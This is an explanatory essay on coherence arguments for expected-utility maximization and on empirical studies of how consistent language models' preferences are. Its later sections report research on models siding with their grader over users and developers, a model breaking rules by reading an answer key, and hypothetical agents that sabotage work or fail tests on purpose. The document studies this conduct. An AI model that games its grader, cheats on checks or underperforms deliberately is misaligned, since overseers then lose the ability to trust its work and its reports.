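In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that no theorem establishes the first step. Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern or in a similar one by Leonard Savage. They do appear in money-pump arguments, but those arguments need further assumptions, and Thornley thinks the assumptions fail in the argument for completeness.

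Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to the Lisbon salary will make it prefer Lisbon. If adding a dollar to either salary still doesn't make it prefer that job, the agent has a gap in its preferences, and no utility function can represent them.

Such an agent might swap a job in Lisbon for one in Oslo, then swap back for a dollar less pay. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they leave it worse off than if it had made neither. But it doesn't have to accept the second swap. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule keeps the Oslo job. If its preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, the rule protects it from every pump of this kind and never makes it act against a preference. According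 to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen formalized this defence in 2023. *Absolutist AI* (2023) likewise accepts that agents with incomplete preferences may follow dominated strategies, but not that they must.

Gustafsson objects that the job in Lisbon is a sunk cost once the agent has given it up, and that the agent should consider only the options still open. That may be right about rationality, but an agent that considers its past refusals loses no money, so there is no selection pressure against the habit. The rule requires the agent to remember what it turned down, so the pump could still work on an agent that responds only to its current input.

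A gap in completeness also weakens the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume complete preferences. For continuity, the book offers only something close to a money pump.

### Committees inside an agent

Wentworth suggested in 2019 treating an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee of subagents, each with a utility function and a veto over any change. The committee accepts a change only if it makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so no series of trades can bring it back to where it started with less money. Wentworth concluded that a system can avoid exploitation without a utility function of its own.

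In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued against this view. Suppose one member wants apples and the other wants oranges. Half of the offers they receive are three oranges for one apple, and the other half are three apples for one orange. If each member can veto a trade, they refuse every offer. If they agree in advance to accept both kinds, each member gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 fruit per offer on average. The committee then trades as if an apple and an orange were worth the same, and it no longer has a gap.

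In the same example, before the committee knows which trade it will be offered, a plan to accept whichever one comes looks better for both members. Once it knows, it prefers neither trade to doing nothing. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that such conflicts are unavoidable when the set of outcomes is rich enough. An agent whose incomplete preferences satisfy the independence axiom will sometimes prefer a lottery to an alternative even though it prefers none of the lottery's possible results to that alternative.

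Wentworth and Lorell's argument requires a suitable mix of offers and members who can bind themselves to an agreement. If every offer is three apples in exchange for an orange, the member who wants oranges has no reason to agree. When both conditions hold, the argument answers part of Thornley's case. Thornley's rule protects agents that know their future offers, but selection penalizes missed gains even when the agent could not have foreseen them.

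Reinforcement learning leaves even less room for gaps because reward is a single number. If each fruit earns one point, an agent that refuses either trade gives up two points. The pressure against gaps comes from the developer's scale for comparing apples with oranges, so the agent doesn't need such a scale of its own.

### Keeping to a plan

Independence is the other disputed axiom. Yudkowsky's essay uses a version of Maurice Allais's experiment in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. With u(0) = 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9u($5m). The second requires 0.45u($5m) > 0.5u($1m), or equivalently 0.9u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

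Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. A coin toss will decide whether you get nothing or go on to a prize, and a switch sets the prize to either the certain million or the 90% chance of five million. Before the toss, you pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If you win the toss, the million is now certain, so you pay another penny to switch back to it.

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) explains how an agent can avoid this loss. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out its plans and if, at each point, it considers only what is still possible. An agent can drop the second condition, which Edward McClennen called resolute choice. It picks the best overall plan and keeps to it, so it never pays the second penny. Gustafsson considers resolute choice irrational, but it does prevent the loss.

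But selection can favour agents that satisfy independence even without a money pump. Suppose the reward is one point per million dollars. Taking the certain million earns 1 point, while the gamble earns 4.5 on average. Over many episodes, training favours the option with the higher average reward, and that average weights each result by its probability. In situations that training covers often, this makes the agent's choices fit expected utility, with reward as the utility.

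### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

Defenders of the argument often reply that they do not rely on the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Some appeal instead to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If you think a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails, you will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and $0.70 for one that pays $1 on tails. You will then have spent $1.30 to receive $1. This is a good argument for having beliefs that obey the laws of probability, but, as Thornley notes, it places no constraint on preferences.

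Yudkowsky considers Abraham Wald's complete class theorem to be the real argument for expected utility. An invented choice of rainwear shows how it works.

| | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 8 | 6 |
| Raincoat | 3 | 7 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |

Neither the umbrella nor going without beats the raincoat in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, with an average of 4 in rain and 8 in dry weather. The raincoat is also never the best choice in expectation, because the umbrella is best when the chance of rain is above one in three and going without is best when it is below. These two facts are connected. Wald proved that, under certain technical conditions, every policy that nothing dominates maximizes the average score for some assignment of probabilities.

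Under this theorem, an agent that avoids dominated strategies maximizes an expected score. Thornley replies that the theorem assumes complete preferences at the start, because each cell of the table already holds a single number.

The theorem also doesn't limit which probabilities the agent uses. Someone who lives in a rainforest and never carries an umbrella fits the theorem, because we can describe them as certain that it will not rain. They are coherent but usually get wet, so coherence doesn't imply near-optimality. The hospital example showed that near-optimality doesn't imply coherence either.

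### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah has disputed the last step of the argument, from having a utility function to pursuing goals. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever it in fact does in each situation and 0 to everything else, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been money-pumped if they wanted to visit Paris. Since any behaviour maximizes some utility function, we can't infer anything about what an agent will do from the fact that it has one.

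*Money-Pump Arguments* restricts this freedom by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference. In training, we could instead treat outcomes as different only if they earn different rewards. The twitching robot no longer qualifies, because it earns little reward. But then the reward function explains the agent's behaviour, and coherence adds little to the explanation.

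Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah's point concerns what is logically possible, whereas we want to know what is likely. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 for access to morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for roughly what originally cost $5. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these purchases, but if the program internally prefers to save money, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

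Grace describes three ways pressure toward coherence could act. The agent may correct itself, its designers or the selection process may correct it, or more consistent rivals may outcompete it. The corrected agent will probably want much the same things as before and waste less. It is unlikely to become a robot that values its own twitching. Because waste makes any goal harder to achieve, Grace expects coherence to make agents more goal-directed on average.

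This seems a fair answer to Shah, but Grace presents it as a set of plausible hypotheses and does not know how strong the pressure is. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, as Allais's experiment shows. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure presumably doesn't apply to systems that lack the relevant kind of preferences.

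### How strong the pressure is

We can estimate the strength for training. Suppose an inconsistency costs the agent c in reward whenever it matters, it matters in a fraction p of episodes, and reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of σ. After m relevant episodes the total loss is mc, while random variation is about σ√m. The loss becomes as large as the noise when m = (σ/c)², which takes

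(σ/c)² / p

episodes in all. If the inconsistency costs 0.01 in one episode in 100,000, and σ is 1, training needs 10,000 occurrences and therefore a billion episodes.

| Invented case, with σ = 1 | Cost each time | Share of episodes | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent exploits the agent in every game | 0.5 | all | 4 |
| The agent repeats work in a common task | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
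| The agent ranks unusual options inconsistently | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion |
| The options are rarer still and differ less | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million | 10 trillion |

These figures assume that noise from the irrelevant episodes doesn't interfere. If it does, the training program has to detect an average loss of pc per episode. In the third case that loss is one ten-millionth of a point, which would take about 100 trillion episodes to detect.

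Training could also remove an inconsistency from a network much sooner than the table suggests. If the network uses the same internal valuation in a thousand situations, each as rare as the one in the third case, an error in that valuation matters a thousand times as often. Training would then need about a million episodes. Broad training on long tasks where an agent can undo its own work should therefore do more to remove inconsistencies than long training on narrow tasks.

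Natural selection against an inconsistency has to overcome genetic drift. Suppose an inconsistency matters in only one life in a thousand, and then reduces the animal's number of offspring by 1%. The selection coefficient is 0.00001. If the consistent and inconsistent versions of the gene start out equally common in a population of 10,000, Kimura's formula gives the consistent one only about a 55% chance of taking over, compared with 50% without selection.

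An adversary changes this calculation by making a rare situation common. KataGo's weakness hardly mattered in games against itself, but it lost nearly every game against an opponent that researchers had trained to exploit that weakness. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that markets and evolution can select only against weaknesses that competitors currently exploit. A self-improving AI could search itself for every possible weakness, as long as the search and the repairs didn't take too many resources.

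An agent choosing among 1,000 options has about 166 million sets of three in which its preferences could form a cycle, and real agents face far more options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that exact expected-utility maximization is intractable, and cites Adam Bales's conclusion that behaving like a maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. An agent with limited computing power does better to correct its most harmful inconsistencies and leave the rest.

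### When selection favours apparent irrationality

Selection may fail to remove inconsistency, but biologists have also found conditions in which selection favours it. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal that maximizes its fitness can make intransitive choices. In 2014 McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston showed the same for an animal that maximizes its rate of food intake, if the food in view carries information about what will be available soon.

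In an invented example, the value of a food is its energy minus the energy the animal could have gained elsewhere in the time it takes to eat it.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Value if other food earns 1 a minute | Value if other food earns 2 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose A appears beside B, and B beside C, only in poor seasons, when other food yields 1 unit a minute. A appears beside C only in rich seasons, when other food yields 2. The best animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. An experimenter unaware of the seasons would record a cycle. The cycle disappears if we count "A in a rich season" and "A in a poor season" as different options, so the animal is irrational only under the description that leaves out the season. But if a laboratory offered all three pairs on the same afternoon, the same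 habits could leave the animal with less food.

Arthur Robson (1996) studied a different case, in which the members of a population share the same luck. Suppose good and bad seasons alternate. A cautious type of animal leaves 1.5 offspring in any season, and a risky type leaves 4 in a good season and 0.2 in a bad one. In a third type, each individual takes the risk with probability one quarter.

| Type | Growth in a good season | Growth in a bad season | Growth over both |
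|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Risky | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mixed | 2.125 | 1.175 | 2.50 |

The risky type has more offspring on average, 2.1 per season, yet it shrinks by a fifth over two seasons because growth multiplies across seasons. If each animal's luck were independent, half of the risky animals would do well every season. The type would grow by a factor of 2.1 each season, or 4.41 over two, and quickly take over.

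A gamble gives an individual an even chance of 4 offspring or 0.2. Selection favours taking it when each individual's luck is independent and refusing it when everyone shares the same luck. The individual's odds are the same in both cases, so no utility function that depends only on its own offspring can produce both choices.

The success of the mixed type also conflicts with expected utility at the level of the individual. A lottery's expected utility always lies between those of its best and worst prizes, so a maximizer never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of its two outcomes. Here selection favours animals with that preference. Biologists call this bet-hedging, and the standard example is a desert plant whose seeds do not all germinate in the same year.

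We can restore expected utility by assigning the utility function to the lineage. A lineage that maximizes the average logarithm of its growth would choose the mixed strategy. The same logarithm favoured certain traders, and *On The Independence Axiom* similarly proposes that individuals should maximize the long-run growth of their wealth. But an observer who expected each animal to maximize its expected offspring would predict the wrong behaviour.

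### What near-optimality does imply

Wentworth calls any result about what selected agents must be like a "selection theorem". One such result follows directly from the definition of near-optimality. An agent whose average reward in training is close to the maximum behaves in training almost as a maximizer of expected reward would. This result applies only to training situations, and the CoinRun agent satisfied it even though it was heading for the wrong place.

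Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something less obvious. They consider an agent that accepts goals from outside, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". The depth of a goal is the number of steps it lists, and a goal may also offer alternatives. They assume that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for various goals can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error is at most

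√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability P. We ask the agent to arrange either that the door opens at most r times in 100 presses, or that it opens more than r times. Its first action commits it to one or the other, and a good agent picks whichever outcome is more likely. If it switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 30, then P is about 0.3. We can reconstruct a model of the agent's whole environment from its choices alone by offering such bets for every state and action.

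For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and at most 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, the error at a depth of 101 could be almost five times P, so the agent may know practically nothing about that event.

The proof requires an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities, and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and not act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the last two conditions. For agents that act at random, however, δ must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin for every bet, still meet the standard, and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that for agents that don't act at random, goals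 with only two alternatives are enough.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's standard. The average error of the reconstructed model still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result supports a weaker conclusion than the one coherence arguments aim for. It concerns what the agent knows, while the agent's goals come from whoever gives the instructions. The same agent will open the door for one user and keep it shut for another, and the theorem does not imply that it prefers either. Richens and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming the axioms of rationality. They also note that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

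Being good at many deep goals is also a much stronger condition than scoring well in training. An agent whose only task is to turn left can be optimal at it without knowing any of the probabilities in its environment. Richens and colleagues proved that even an agent that is optimal at every goal it can complete in the next step need not reveal anything about those probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

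## How coherent trained language models are

Language models are convenient for testing whether heavy training makes agents coherent, because they can answer thousands of questions about their preferences. Several groups have measured how consistent those answers are, and their results seem to conflict, mainly because they used different tests. Most of the tests check whether a model ranks options consistently, not whether its preferences fit expected utility.

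### How researchers measure a model's preferences

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences by forced choice. They describe two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", label them A and B, and let the model reply only with a letter. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes and 23 models. Because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, and may favour whichever option comes first, they generally asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

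They then fitted a random-utility model. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and assumes that the utility behind any single answer varies around μ with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and σ is 0.7 for both, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. A computer finds the values that best match the recorded choices, and the researchers test them on comparisons they had left out.

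| Measure | What researchers check | Bearing on expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | How often A beats B, B beats C and C beats A | Necessary, but concerns ranking only |
| Fit | How well one set of utilities predicts new choices | Concerns ranking only |
| Stability | Whether choices survive rewording and reordering | Necessary for any fixed ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether a clearly worse third option changes the odds between two others | Indirect, and not the independence axiom |
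| Lottery test | Whether a gamble's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities | Direct |

An agent can rank outcomes consistently and still make risky choices that don't maximize the expected value of any utility function, as many people do in Allais's experiment. Fitted utilities do not rule this out. If a model always prefers A to B and B to C, any three descending numbers describe its ranking equally well. The gaps between the fitted utilities depend on how often the model's choices vary and on the assumption that this variation follows a normal distribution.

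### Cycles become rarer in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1% of triples in the largest. A model choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible results of three comparisons form a cycle. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, relabelled the options or inserted the questions into a programming task.

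This is good evidence that capable models have a fairly consistent ranking. But 500 outcomes form 20.7 million triples, so even a 1% rate would mean about 200,000 cycles. Many of the comparisons are also easy, since almost any ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid strike. Three outcomes that a model values about equally can still form a cycle up to a quarter of the time.

A model doesn't have to act on answers like these. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models start on whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions, mostly from Quora, and answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark and began to work on it. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate.

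Part of this trend comes from models that favour the first or second option because of its position. When Wang and colleagues removed the models with a strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on Quora. On GDPval it was −0.25 among the 13 remaining models, which could easily be chance.

Researchers disagree about whether such a bias counts as incoherence. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model that answers "A" to a certain pair in both orders as indifferent between the two outcomes, and this assumption improved their predictions of other choices. Wang and colleagues randomize the order and count what the model chose, so a model that always took the first option would have cycles in about a quarter of its triples. Averaging over both orders is reasonable for testing whether a model has an underlying ranking, but Wang and colleagues' method is better for testing whether someone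 could exploit the model, because a trader who decides the order of the offers can use the bias.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found few cycles even in small models. They offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and required an immediate answer without reasoning. They corrected for position and then checked triples in which the first two choices formed a chain. The third choice agreed with the chain in 95.7% to 100% of cases for eleven of the models, and in 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so these figures are not comparable with the 1% figure from Mazeika and colleagues. A simple formula is also enough to rank portfolios consistently when they differ in only two numbers.

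### Small improvements are a harder test

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used. They made seven versions of each outcome, ordered from worst to best. The versions differed in the intensity of one property, such as how good a generator is, rather than in quantity, such as how many generators there are.

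Each version then competed 20 times against each of 30 fixed statements. As the versions improve, the share of contests they win against a given statement should never fall. The coherence score is the percentage of the 3,000 resulting win-rate curves that never fall.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of its family) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
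| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning beat the standard model without it, and the middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. In the other families reasoning helped only a little, and it made GLM-4.5 worse, so the evidence that reasoning matters more than size comes mainly from one family.

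The models understood the ladders. When they saw two versions of the same outcome side by side, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But their consistency varied by subject. With reasoning switched on, the average score was 89% for outcomes about life and species, based on only four ladders, and 39% for personal freedom, based on only three.

The score is strict enough to fail a curve where one version wins 90% of its contests and the next better version wins 85%, even though the model prefers both versions to the rival statement, which involves no cycle. It is also too lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. If a model always answered "A", every version would win half its contests and the model would get a perfect score.

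Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest and had unusually flat curves. With reasoning, only 58% of its curves had a statistically reliable upward trend, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which had one of the lowest scores. Reasoning also made reliable upward trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so flatter curves may account for some of the improvement. But a flat curve can be correct, since a consistent model should reject all seven versions if the rival statement is much better than any of them.

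The studies are compatible because they compared different ranges of models and measured different kinds of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared models across a very wide range of capability and counted contradictions between whole outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues mostly compared fairly capable models and looked for small dips between neighbouring versions. A model can rank very different outcomes well and still be erratic about small improvements. Stronger models may therefore have fewer cycles even if the largest member of a modern family is not the most consistent on ladders.

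Both kinds of study suggest that reasoning improves coherence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models that reasoned before answering had much weaker position biases. On GDPval their average bias equalled odds of 1.8 to 1 in favour of one position, compared with 11 to 1 for models that did not reason.

### Gambles and delays

The lottery test is the closest of these measures to the claim about expected-utility maximizers. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They calculated each gamble's utility from the answers and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The difference shrank as models grew, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average over the possible candidates.

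This supports the claim that training makes models more like expected-utility maximizers, but less strongly than it may seem. A small average error doesn't rule out Allais's pattern, which appears only in certain pairs of gambles. A true expected-utility maximizer could also fail the test, because the spacing of the fitted utilities depends on an assumption about noise, and its actual utilities might be spaced differently.

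Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models act on their utilities when they can answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases. This is far better than chance when there are many options, but a strict maximizer would always choose that option.

As models grew, their choices about delayed payments became less coherent in one respect. The choices better fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a payment n months away is proportional to 1/(1 + kn). If k is 0.1, an agent that discounts this way prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, because the later payment is worth only $982 to it now. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months. After 12 months, it will reverse that preference and take the $1,000.

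No fixed utility function describes an agent whose preference between the same two payments reverses as the payment dates get closer. Humans discount in a similar way, so the models may have learned the pattern from human writing. If so, imitating humans made the models less coherent in this respect, and larger models imitated them better.

Buchanan and Foster estimated attitudes to risk by assuming that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ at

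V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

This is the expected value of a quadratic utility function, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. That difference is large enough to change which portfolio a model chooses. Given a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%, the formula predicts that Qwen 3 (8B) takes the risky portfolio and Ministral 3 the safe one.

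The formula fitted the choices of most models well. But Buchanan and Foster assumed expected utility to estimate β, so the good fit is weak evidence for that assumption. A rule such as "return minus a multiple of the standard deviation" might fit about as well, and it can violate the independence axiom.

The models did worst at ignoring irrelevant options. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, the odds between those two changed. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. The lowest score corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, which could turn an even choice into a 94% preference. A model with a strong initial preference usually keeps the same ranking after such a shift, but when a model is nearly indifferent, whoever selects the options it sees can influence its choice.

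### Whether errors are consistent

Tests of preferences don't show how a model fails at a task. A capable agent with the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same direction each time, while an erratic one should fail differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

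Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. With a squared measure of error, a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0%. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 10% of the time has a bias² of 0.12 and a variance of 0.48, so its incoherence is 80%.

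Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind today's strongest models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about risky AI behaviour. On every task, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, but that does not fully explain the rise. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

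This is compatible with the finding that reasoning makes preferences more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all but Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning on a question may be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Averaging the answers from several attempts also helped, since variance is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. An agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

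Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were more incoherent or about the same, and this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

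Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But a high incoherence score does not mean that a model's errors are aimless. Under the squared measure, a model that makes the same mistake in a fraction e of its attempts, and is otherwise right, has an incoherence of 1 − e. An agent that sabotaged one job in ten, always in the same way, would therefore count as 90% incoherent. The formula alone does not produce the results, however, since larger models became both more accurate and more coherent on easy questions.

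Bias is also measured relative to the correct answer, not the model's goal. A model with the goal of failing a test could pick wrong answers at random, and its errors would look incoherent even though they served that goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the training objective for their tasks was probably close to what developers intended. If developers reward the wrong thing, more capable models could make fewer random errors and pursue the wrong objective more consistently.

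The study is a reason not to assume that a model that fails at a long task was competently pursuing a different goal. It provides little evidence about whether a model's preferences fit expected utility theory, because an agent can have perfectly coherent preferences and still carry out its plans badly.

### Longer training and the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked more directly for a consistent aim. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single RL run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

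Better memory in the later versions would not by itself explain this, because it should help them recall both sides' wishes. The result fits van der Weij and colleagues' prediction that training favours strategies that work across many environments. It is also some of the best evidence that longer RL can change a model's aims as well as its skill.

The experiment covered only one run of one model, and it measured which side the model took, but not whether its preferences satisfied the axioms. A model could favour its grader more and more often while its other choices remained full of cycles. If siding with the grader came to dominate all its choices, its behaviour would approach that of an agent maximizing expected reward, but we cannot infer from a trend in that direction how far it will go.

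### Coherence that developers train in

General training pressure can make language models more coherent, but developers also train for coherence deliberately. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) distinguish this deliberately trained coherence from coherence that improves with scale. Developers reward models for admitting uncertainty, train them to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes, and give them a stable character. If a new model is more consistent than its predecessor, any of these methods could be the reason.

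Comparisons of the same model before and after such training would help separate the causes, but few exist. In the ladder experiment, GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% after its initial training on text and 79.5% after further training, both times without reasoning. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Ajayi and colleagues read the first version's preferences from its internal probabilities, which almost never tie, so even tiny dips count as failures. The further training also combined many methods, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

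Deliberate training can give a model particular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained another small Llama model towards chosen values of β. When the target was 0.0045, the trained model's estimated β was 0.00456.

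That model became more coherent in some respects and less in others. It treated identical portfolios more equally than before, but its transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.958 and its score for ignoring irrelevant options fell from 0.920 to 0.800. These experiments show that a network can learn to make choices that roughly match a given utility function. Because the developers supplied that function, the experiments leave open whether ordinary training would have the same effect.

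A model's behaviour can also depend on what has just happened to it. Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, and the rate at which it broke the rules by reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. A fixed ranking of outcomes measured in a fresh conversation would not predict this, although a utility function that includes the history of rejections could describe it. Further training made the model less likely to break rules after the same rejections, so developers can remove some of this dependence if they look for it.

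Some preferences seem to have arisen without anyone intending them. Wang and colleagues found that models were more inclined to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, and that this difference grew with capability. Nearly all the models also preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective essay they write when they can choose any topic. A model in training usually has to do whatever task it is given, so its choices between tasks are rarely rewarded. Such preferences may be by-products of selection for something else, like the floppy ears of the foxes Belyaev bred for tameness, and they can be consistent even if no selection pressure made them so.
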